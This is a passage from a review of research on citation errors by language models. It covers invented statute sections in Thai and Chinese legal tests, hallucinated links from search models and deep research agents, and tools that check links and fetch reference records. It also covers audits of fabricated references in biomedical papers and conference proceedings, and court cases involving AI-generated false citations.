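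Models probably do have a default that the supplied text must overcome. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases, without any statutes, and asked which provisions applied. The Civil Code of 2021 governed half of the cases, and the older laws it replaced governed the other half. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.70 on the Civil Code cases and below 0.25 on the older-law cases. In most errors, the model cited the Civil Code where an older law governed.

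When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or its predecessor, the models were right at least 88% of the time, so ignorance of the old laws doesn't explain their preference for current law. A hint about how laws apply over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from 0.13 to 0.50. If models have a similar preference for current Thai law, the old text that Akarajaradwong and colleagues supplied often contradicted the models' default answers, and it still improved their answers.

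*Legal-R1* (2026), which describes a system that searches for Chinese statutes before it answers, gives two examples of a page overriding a model's memory. Without the search, the model recited an old version of an article on consumer rights that lacked a clause on personal information. With the search, it gave the current version. When asked for Article 36 of another law, the model recited Article 32 from memory but gave the correct article with the search. Both cases were chosen as illustrations, but in each the model had a definite wrong memory, which isn't certain in the Thai experiment.

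Researchers disagree about whether larger models rely less on the text they are given. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) summarises earlier work in which larger models often answered from memory when the text conflicted with it, depending partly on how coherent and reliable the text seemed. In the Thai experiment, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer were among the models that recalled the most law, and they also gained the most from the correct version of an amended section (0.45 points each). However, they are better at applying law in general, which could hide a stronger tendency to answer from memory. Akarajaradwong and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models with swapped versions.

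Other alterations to the text test something slightly different. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaced the real citations in court opinions with invented ones and asked a model to choose the matching holding. The model's F1 score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, so it was not relying on famous case names. But about 90% of each prompt was unchanged, and the model never had to write a citation. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite legal texts so that they point towards a wrong answer without stating it, for example by changing when a provision takes effect. An answer based on the rewritten text counts as wrong, even though it may show that the tested model read the text closely.

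### The errors that remain

Even with the Act in the prompt, 67 of the trained model's quotations in the Canadian test had no match. Xu and colleagues did not sort these quotations, which could be of several kinds.

Some are probably altered quotations. A language model predicts each word even when it copies, so it may write a common legal phrase in place of the rarer one in the text. Replacing "hindering" with "preventing" in the embassy exercise would be enough to make a short quotation fail.

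Others may come from outside the text. Acts refer to one another, and a model might quote a related Act that it partly remembers. The program searched only the Act in question, so it would have marked even a perfect quotation from another law as unsupported. In the Japanese study, the supplied text did not include the precedents for any model. Choi and colleagues do not separate precedents from statutes within each setting, so the 126 false mentions that o3 still made with the statutes in its prompt could be mostly or entirely precedents, in which case they would not show that it misread the statutes.

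Strict matching accounts for an unknown share of the 67 failures. The program extracted everything in quotation marks, which could include a remark by someone in the scenario or a word in scare quotes, neither of which would appear in the Act. This problem can't explain the closed-book results, however. Even if all 67 failures were false alarms of this kind, and the model produced just as many without the Act, 160 of its 227 unsupported closed-book quotations would remain unexplained.

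The choice of rule also affects the open-book rate. Only 68.9% of the trained model's quotations were verbatim, and another 11% or so passed under the looser tiers, which allow for omitted text. If only verbatim quotations counted as correct, the error rate would be 31.1% instead of 19.5%. In their test of citation checkers, Liu and colleagues are stricter about omissions, accepting them only where an ellipsis marks the gap.

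Measuring how much each failed quotation differs from the closest passage in the Act would settle much of this. A difference of one or two words would suggest a copying error. A quotation that resembles nothing in the Act could be checked against other statutes and the question.

Even a model that copies the text accurately can reach the wrong conclusion. When the prompt included the court's own sections, the commercial models in the Thai test reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and the open models in 39% to 79%.

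## What retrieval leaves unsolved

In the experiments with supplied text, someone had already found the right law and put it in the prompt. People who use a legal assistant or a chatbot with web search leave that job to the system, which can fail at several points. With the Canadian embassy question from earlier, for example:

- The model has a search tool but does not use it, and cites a section from memory.
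- The search returns a different Act, or an outdated version of the right one, and the model cites that.
- The search returns section 4(4), but the model writes the citation from memory and gives a different number.
- The model cites section 4(4) correctly, but for a claim the section does not make, such as that diplomats may buy flats to rent out.

A model can still fabricate a citation if it skips the search or ignores what it found when writing the citation. It can also cite the wrong Act or attach a correct citation to a false claim, though in both cases the source is real.

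### Whether the model searches

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ran their 33 models on the Thai cases with a search tool. Each model could make unlimited queries, and each query returned the ten closest matches among the statute sections in force when the court decided the case. With the tool, the rate of invented sections was 0.0%, to one decimal place, for all 13 commercial models. The table gives the rates for some weaker models.

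| Model | Searches per case | Invented sections, from memory | Invented sections, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 2.9 | 53.0% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.9 | 44.3% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.3 | 37.6% | 0.7% |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 4.7 | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 10.3 | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0 | 23.8% | 23.8% |

OpenThaiGPT never called the search tool, so having it made no difference. Qwen3-8B and OpenThai 2.0 Legal never called it either, and invented 19.2% and 19.4% of their sections. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the rate depends only on whether the model searches. That explains the extremes well, but Nemotron 3 Nano Omni searched as often as Nemotron 3 Nano and had a rate 13 times as high. Omni may have averaged 2.9 searches while not searching at all in many cases. Separate rates for answers with and without a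 search would settle this, but the published figures do not include them.

Post-training can change how often a model searches. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni stopped using the search tool after the further training on Thai legal text that produced OpenThai 2.0 Legal. Z.ai's legal training raised GLM 5.3 Flash's searches from 10.3 to 16.1 per case and lowered its rate of invented sections from 1.1% to 0.0%. All these models could have retrieved the text by searching, so the missing-text view alone can't explain why some of them kept inventing sections.

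The test also made correct citation easier than it is in ordinary writing. Every version of a section has its own identifier, and a model that had searched could cite the section by copying its identifier from the search result. A model drafting a brief has to write out the name of the law and the section number, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

### Finding the right law

A model that invents no citations may still fail to find the law it needs. In the fuller test of 13 open models, the search tool returned the court's sections 48% of the time. This fell to 40% when the index held only current law, partly because repealed sections were missing. For cases that depended on repealed law, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that searching the law in force at the time raised grades by an average of 0.47 points out of 10. Muse Glimmer, which searched about 16 times per case, gained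 1.51 points, while models that rarely searched gained nothing.

The commercial models cited most of the sections that the court relied on, along with many others. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 88% of the court's sections, but those made up only 39% of the sections it cited. The other 61% are not necessarily misgrounded. Across models, when an answer cited all the court's sections and at least as many others, 78% of the others came from the same Act as one of the court's sections. These answers also scored better than their model's average. However, nobody checked whether each section supported the sentence that cited it.

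### Links from search models and research agents

A model that isn't limited to a closed collection of statutes can write a web address it never visited. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten commercial systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. Eight were models with ordinary web search, and two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly, read what they find and write a long report.

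A program requested each address. When an address failed, the program looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao and colleagues call a dead link "stale" if the archive has a copy, since the page must once have existed, and "hallucinated" if it has none. These are the results for six of the ten systems:

| System | Links | Dead | Dead and not in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
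| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The published counts for all ten systems add up to 23,269 links, although the abstract gives a total of 53,090.

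These percentages are not directly comparable with the fabrication rates given so far, because a real article with an invented address counts here as hallucinated rather than as having a metadata error. Rao and colleagues also describe their figures as conservative lower bounds, which is too confident, because the archive has never saved many real pages, and those count as hallucinated if they disappear. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 links with unclear responses in a real browser, 89% either worked or were only blocking automated visitors. The main count left out the most common kind of blocking, but it treated timeouts and other server errors as dead links, and some of those pages may have been fine.

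Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents hallucinate more links than ordinary search models, 10.7% compared with 4.8%. Google's agent accounts for the whole difference, because it supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than the search models' average. Two systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro provide a more informative comparison, with a rate of 4.8% for ordinary search and 13.3% for Google's agent. Reports from Google's agent averaged 113 links, about 15 of them hallucinated by this definition. OpenAI's averaged 41 links, with one or two hallucinated. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend the addresses of several pages it has read, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has opened. They could not test this without access to the companies' systems.

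Archive records suggest where the dead links came from. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, as expected if they came from a slightly outdated search index. The four GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models gave about 110 dead links in total, none of which had an archived copy. If these addresses had come from search results, a few should have been real pages that had since gone offline. The models more likely generated them from memory, even though they could search.

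A second test used somewhat newer models and 2,177 questions in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links the models gave, 8.2% were dead. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare. The dead links include some to pages that once existed, so these rates don't show how many addresses the models invented. GPT-5.1's rate also depends on an assumption about its Reddit links, which made up 18% of its total. Reddit limits automated checks, so Rao and colleagues opened a sample by hand and then assumed that all the Reddit links worked.

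### Checking links before answering

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program called urlhealth, which classifies a link as working, dead but archived, dead with no archived copy, or unclear in its response. The models used it to check and replace their own links on 435 of the questions.

| Model | Confirmed broken without checking | Confirmed broken with checking | Unclear with checking |
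|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are less certain than they look. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives GPT-5.1 a broken-link rate of 2.4% with checking, and Rao and colleagues do not explain why this differs from the final rate. Many links also remained unclear. If 11% of those were dead, as in the browser check, the broken-link rate would rise by about one percentage point for Gemini and two for each of the others.

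GPT-5.1 also gave far fewer links per question in this test (11) than in the larger one (about 46), so it may have improved partly by dropping doubtful sources instead of finding better ones.

A model also has to act on the check's results. In a preliminary run, the small model gpt-5-nano called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. 7.5% of the links in its final answers still didn't work. This result, like the Thai ones, suggests that a tool helps only as far as training has taught the model to use it.

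### Bibliographic records written after a search

A scientist who knows which paper to cite may ask a model to write the reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on this task, all with web search. The prompt gave the title and first author of a real paper and asked for its record in BibTeX, a format that splits a reference into labelled fields. Because the paper was real and the prompt named it, nearly all the errors were incorrect metadata or details of another paper.

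The three models produced 2,793 records for 931 papers. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were correct in every field. The commonest error was to leave a field out (10.1% of fields). Another 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% had no identifiable source, and 1.0% belonged to a different work. The drop in accuracy from famous papers to recent ones, mentioned earlier, was steepest in the numerical fields:

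| Field | Correct, famous papers | Correct, recent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Title | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 41.4% |

The author figures are generous because a record needed only the first author's surname to pass, and the prompt usually supplied it. Requiring every surname lowers the overall figure from 90.7% to 79.6%. Of the 310 records that failed only under this stricter rule, 33% had a shortened author list, 27% differed only in how the names were formatted, and the rest had extra or wrong names. Many of the title errors were small differences in formatting.

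The models searched for 97.4% of the records, so failing to search explains few of these errors. Consulting more sources didn't guarantee more accurate records. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per record and got 81.4% of its fields right, while Gemini 3 Flash consulted 8 and got 88.9% right. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 records, 48 of them for famous papers, and got 85.1% of those fields right, compared with 91.7% for famous papers in general, so it was not especially good at picking out the records it could get right without searching.

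Looking at which errors occur together helps distinguish a wrong source from a badly written record. When the type of publication, author or year was wrong, the journal and DOI were usually wrong too (74% to 91% of the time, depending on the pair of fields). Here the model had probably taken the record of another paper, or of a preprint instead of the published version. Other records had a single wrong field, such as the page numbers, but otherwise clearly described the right paper.

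### Fetching the record from a database

A program can avoid many of these errors by copying the publisher's record so that the model doesn't have to write one. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib that takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the matching record through a server run by the reference manager Zotero, or from Crossref if that fails. In the better of two arrangements, the model searched and wrote a record as before, then revised it in a separate step using the fetched record. The share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct records from 50.9% to 78.3%.

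When the model searched, fetched and wrote in a single process, it improved less than the two-step version and introduced more errors into text that had been correct, with a regression rate of 4.8% compared with 0.8%. In a single process, the model has to decide which of several sources to trust as it writes, instead of only comparing an existing draft with an official record.

The measured gain is probably too high, because Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build the answer key. They supplemented it with other databases and accepted any published version of a paper, but a model that copied Zotero's record would often match the key even where Zotero was wrong. Publishers' records are still the natural standard for a reference list, so this casts more doubt on the size of the gain than on the conclusion that fetching helps.

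Fetching a record can't correct a wrong choice of paper. If the model supplies a working DOI for an unrelated article, as GPT-4o often did in Linardon and colleagues' test, the retrieval tool will return an accurate record of that article. Comparing the title in the record with the title the model gave would catch this error, but it wouldn't detect when a real paper fails to support the sentence that cites it.

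### Real sources that do not support the claim

Misgrounded citations are harder to count because someone has to read the source. Rao and colleagues summarise two earlier measurements. In a 2023 audit of search engines that write answers, Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Du and colleagues (2025), who compiled the 100 research questions used in the link study, found citation accuracy of 78% to 94% across deep research systems. The two results can't be compared to measure progress because the first is a share of sentences and the second scores citations. Du and colleagues' figures also depend on the assumption that the cited pages can be opened.

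*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2024) assessed leading commercial legal research tools. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites that study for the point that hallucinations in legal writing are often confident claims with citations that don't support them. If wrong or unsupported statements count as hallucinations, a tool could cite only real cases and still have a high error rate. An error rate for such tools can therefore be compared with the rate of invented Thai sections only if both studies count the same kinds of error.

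Demir and Canbaz built a benchmark to test whether models can catch this kind of error. American lawyers often add a short explanation in brackets after a case citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". Demir and Canbaz used a language model, guided by real briefs, to write 3,396 such explanations for 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter were accurate. Half contradicted the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or crediting the majority's reasoning to the dissent. The remaining quarter added something the decision does not mention, such as a plausible detail or a discussion of another precedent.

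Seven models then received each explanation with the full text of the decision and had to label it supported, refuted or not found. The most serious error is to accept a false explanation as supported. This table gives the rates for five of the models:

| Model | Accepted, though the decision contradicts it | Accepted, though the decision does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
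| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Every model was worse at detecting missing support than at detecting a contradiction. One passage is enough to confirm a contradiction, but confirming that something is absent requires considering the whole decision. Explanations that brought in a precedent the decision never mentions were the hardest to label, with an average accuracy of 72%. Llama 3.3 labelled only 24% of them correctly.

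Demir and Canbaz read the 27 explanations that at least six models got wrong, and found that models often relied on their general legal knowledge. One explanation described an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The decision cites only the section number of the traffic law, but the description fits that section. Demir and Canbaz count "supported" as an error because the words don't appear in the decision. A practising lawyer might well accept the explanation, so a few of these failures may come from an overly strict label.

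These results probably overstate how well models would check real briefs. The false explanations followed set recipes, and the best-performing model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also extracted the example explanations from the briefs and apparently written the test items. The checkers also received the right court decision every time. The benchmark measures how well models detect unsupported claims, not how often legal research tools make them.

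### Does retrieval remove fabrication or replace it?

Researchers disagree about whether retrieval largely solves the problem of invented sources. Wu and colleagues (2025) checked the web addresses in models' medical citations and concluded that models with retrieval avoid hallucinating links. Rao and colleagues dispute this, citing their own results. They accept that a system can't fabricate a link if it can only cite from a known collection, but argue that commercial products may still write addresses from memory.

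The Thai results support Wu and colleagues' conclusion for models that search a fixed collection and copy the identifiers they find. Nemotron 3 Nano had memorized almost no Thai law, yet its rate of invented sections fell from 44.3% to 0.5% with retrieval. The evidence against the conclusion comes from the open web, where at least some of the GPT models' dead links were probably invented, though uneven archiving makes the exact share uncertain. Most of the systems in the open-web study are at least one generation old, so newer ones may behave differently.

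Another claim is that retrieval replaces invented sources with misgrounded ones. Testing this requires counting both kinds of error in the same model with and without search, as Sun and Peng did in their work on magnetic materials. Abstracts contradicted 7% of the citations from their searching agent and 17% of those the same model produced from memory. The test was small, and an abstract can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, but the results don't suggest that misgrounding increased.

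Search can seem to replace fabricated citations with misgrounded ones, which cite real sources for the wrong claims, perhaps because misgrounded citations make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a model gives 100 citations from memory, of which 25 are fabricated and 17% of the other 75, or about 13, are misgrounded. With search, it fabricates none and misgrounds 7 of 100. Misgrounded citations have fallen from 13 to 7, but they have gone from about a third of the errors to all of them.

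The number of misgrounded citations can still rise if the system cites more. At 94% accuracy, the top of the range that Du and colleagues found, a report with 113 links would contain about seven citations that do not support the text. A model answering the same question from memory might give only two or three citations. Urlhealth and clibib would not flag any of the seven as long as the links worked and the records were correct. To find them, a person or another model would have to read the sources.

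## Fabricated citations in published papers and court filings

The rates given so far come from tests, in which researchers count every citation a model writes. Scientists and lawyers find many of their sources without a model, and they can delete a false citation before they publish a paper or file a brief. Fabricated citations should therefore be much rarer in papers and court filings than in tests, and measured rates in published papers are in fact much lower.

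### The audit of biomedical papers

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. (Maxim Topaz also led the 26-model test described earlier.) Of the papers' 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed number. A program fetched the record for each number and compared it with the reference. Where the two disagreed, the program filtered out parsing errors, and a small Claude model removed references that looked like careless versions of real titles. The program then searched four indexes for the remaining titles and counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of them.

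Of the references checked, 4,046 were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers published in early 2026 (up to mid-February) it was one in 277.

Three reviewers checked 500 entries by hand and estimated the program's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabrications. They did not measure recall, and the program may have missed many fabrications. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed number, so the program could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects that publishers' software attached many of these numbers by matching references to the nearest real record. If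 so, most fabrications could be among the 28.5 million references that the audit skipped, which Topaz and colleagues describe as mainly websites, books and other works that PubMed does not index.

### Affected papers and fabricated references

The letter also gives a "fabrication rate" of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026. One paper in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so the higher figure must be the number of fabricated references, an average of about 1.6 per affected paper.

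| Period | Papers with a fabrication, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references, per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.5 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 21.8 (whole year) | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| Early 2026 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold, and the number of fabricated references rose more than twelvefold. Press reports often fail to distinguish the two measures. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the rates in the right-hand column, then a "fabrication rate" of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. This second pair almost certainly refers to affected papers, not fabricated references. The whole audit found 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. If the second pair referred to references, nearly every paper would have to be a review for the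 average to reach 16.4.

### A much larger estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 146,932 fabricated references appeared in 2025. They checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. The rest were a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

| Collection | Main subjects | References checked | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
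|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August, so the annual total rests on the assumption that the trend continued. The PubMed Central number is too large for a 10% sample, so Zhao and colleagues presumably scaled it up to the whole archive.

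The choice of collections explains little of the difference from the *Lancet* audit. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August estimate. Its 8,140 fabricated references that month are twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in three years. At about 39 checked references per paper, their rate for late 2025 was about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is 20 times as high.

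Most of the gap probably exists because the methods differed in which references they could catch. Zhao and colleagues searched for the title of every academic reference, whether or not it had an identifier, so they could detect an invented paper with no PubMed number. They first compared the titles with a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of them. After a language model removed non-academic sources and cleaned up badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they looked these up in Google Scholar.

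This audit, mentioned earlier, subtracts the share of titles that already failed to match before language models, which lowers the estimate. For example, if 1.0% of titles had failed before 2023 and 1.3% failed now, the estimate would be 0.3%.

The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, because a program and a model screened each reference individually. The larger figure could be too high if, for instance, the indexes had become slower to add new papers. It could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented paper that other authors had copied would pass.

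They have other evidence that language models caused much of the increase. Estimated fabrication rises with the estimated use of models in writing, both across arXiv's subject areas (a correlation of 0.44) and across individual papers. The false references also resemble those that models produce in tests. When the authors named in them matched real people, those people had 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references, which fits the preference for famous names described earlier.

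Both teams found the sharpest rise from mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. But preprints, which appear within days, show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to use AI search and research assistants around mid-2024, though their data do not record which tools authors used.

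### Conference papers and the physical sciences

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. A program flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it could not match. The researchers checked these by hand for fabrications, stopping at the first in each paper, and found one in 295 papers. Twenty were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%.

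The program probably missed some fabricated references, which would make these shares too low, because it looked mainly at references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference. However, it also counted a reference as fabricated if a similar paper existed but at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. Some of the 295 papers may therefore contain only metadata errors.

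Conferences in neighbouring fields show similar increases. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a computing education conference, *Testing Our Foundations* counted 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports that final checks for ACL 2026 found citations of nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

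In 2025, the rate at the language conferences was about 12 times the biomedical rate. Researchers who study language models probably use them more, but the measured rate also depends on the method. In November 2026, Topaz's team published an audit of 500,000 papers in computing, engineering and the physical sciences. According to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), the audit found suspect references in only 11.1 of every 10,000 papers on computer science and AI, or 0.11%. That figure seems to cover the whole period from 2023, and the audit checked only references with a DOI, which citations of preprints and conference papers often lack.

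Across all its fields, this newer audit flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts checked 400 of the references and confirmed that 85.8% of those were fictitious. The share of affected papers rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. It was highest in physics and lowest in chemistry. Most affected papers had one or two flagged references, but 27 papers with at least five accounted for over a third of all flagged references.

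Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to many papers rather than a few bad ones. In their data, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references grew much faster than the share in which at least half were unmatched. Many authors let one or two false references through, while a few publish long lists of them.

### From test rates to published rates

In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of references. Their own estimates for papers run from 0.21% to 1.91%. A simple formula shows how both can be right. Leaving aside references that people invent, the share of published references that are fabricated is:

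published rate = s × f × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of references that authors took from a model, f is the model's fabrication rate, and r is the share of false references that somebody removes before publication. Very different values give the 0.27% estimated for PubMed Central:

| References taken from a model (s) | Model's fabrication rate (f) | False references removed (r) | Published rate |
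|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 50% | 0.27% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 50% | 0.27% |
| 30% | 9% | 90% | 0.27% |

An audit measures only the rate of fabricated citations in published documents, so it can't confirm or refute a test of how often a model fabricates them. A few authors who copy citations from a poor model can produce the same published rate as many authors who check the output of a better one.

The formula also shows how fabrication can increase in papers while models improve. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports on an analysis that repeated well-known tests of model behaviour on 20 models. The newer ones hardly ever attributed information to nonexistent academic sources. However, the analysis was a blog post without peer review, its result depends on the prompts, and models released in 2026 still fabricated many references in the 26-model test.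 Topaz attributes the rise in fabricated citations in papers to more people using models, including older ones. In the formula, this means that s has grown faster than f has fallen.

Researchers have partial evidence about r. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, all with unmatched references, to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. They also estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent citations submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check references. So reviewers and moderators remove relatively few false references, but these figures don't count the ones that authors delete before submission, which leave no trace.

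### Court filings

The best-known court case is Mata v. Avianca, the source of the invented Varghese decision examined earlier. The lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions in their brief, and when the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, largely because they had stood by the false cases. In a later case, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist.

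That 23% is similar to the rates in some tests, but it comes from a case that became known because of its false citations. A fair estimate would also need to include briefs in which every cited case was real.

Judges have also cited fabricated cases. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a federal judge's order cited a nonexistent appeals court decision. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated an injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

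Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the most complete public list of such incidents. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. It had 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

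These entries include errors other than fabricated citations. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. Judges also differ on which errors count as fabricated citations, and the definition in Jimenez-Fogarty is narrow.

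### Why the court count is not a rate

A false citation reaches Charlotin's list only if someone notices it, the court discusses it in a written decision, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds that decision. The count rises if any of these becomes more likely, even if lawyers file no more false citations than before. Free tools have made false citations easier to notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes one that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener.

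A rate also needs a total, such as the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, and nobody has that number. In October 2026, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries for people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. These counts don't show that self-represented people are more careless, since they might use AI more often or have opponents who check their citations more closely. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker*, gives the same warning about a British collection, in which 64% of the entries concern people without lawyers.

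The count also cannot show that the problem is small, because it leaves out the cases courts missed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, which may be true of the ones courts have caught.

Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 seem to show a decline, with 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better models and tools, but late recording could account for some of the fall. His list grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, while the quarterly counts imply only about 700 new decisions in that period if the second-quarter cases were spread evenly. Charlotin must therefore have added many older decisions, and he will probably add more to the latest quarters too. Courts also take time to rule, so a November decision may concern a brief written with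 a model from the spring.

An audit like those done on journals would avoid these problems. Researchers could draw a random sample of briefs, check every citation, and report the share that do not exist. Federal filings would be the easiest to sample because one system, PACER, holds them all. But most American cases are in state courts, and Hicks notes that state filings are much harder to collect.

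### Where the false citations came from

Courts seldom establish which model produced a false citation. Vaquill AI's count lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. Courts named ChatGPT most often, but this may only reflect how many people use it. About 30 to 40 entries named a product sold specifically to lawyers. Even knowing the product does not establish which version of a model it ran, or whether that model searched for the case or wrote the citation from memory.

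A British case is unusual because the source of the fabricated citation is at least partly known. According to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, and *The Guardian* understood that it came from an AI answer during an internet search. If so, access to search did not prevent the fabrication. It is unclear whether the system misread a page it had found, repeated a false citation from one, or wrote the case name without using the results.

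Published papers usually reveal even less about how they were written, and a false reference in one does not prove that its author used a language model. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent ACL paper listed in Google Scholar, and more than one real paper cites it. An author could have copied that reference by hand or through a reference manager without using a model, even if a model originally invented it.

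Some fabrications also come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts. CIDRAP describes one suspicious pattern from the *Lancet* audit, in which two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Together, the papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria.

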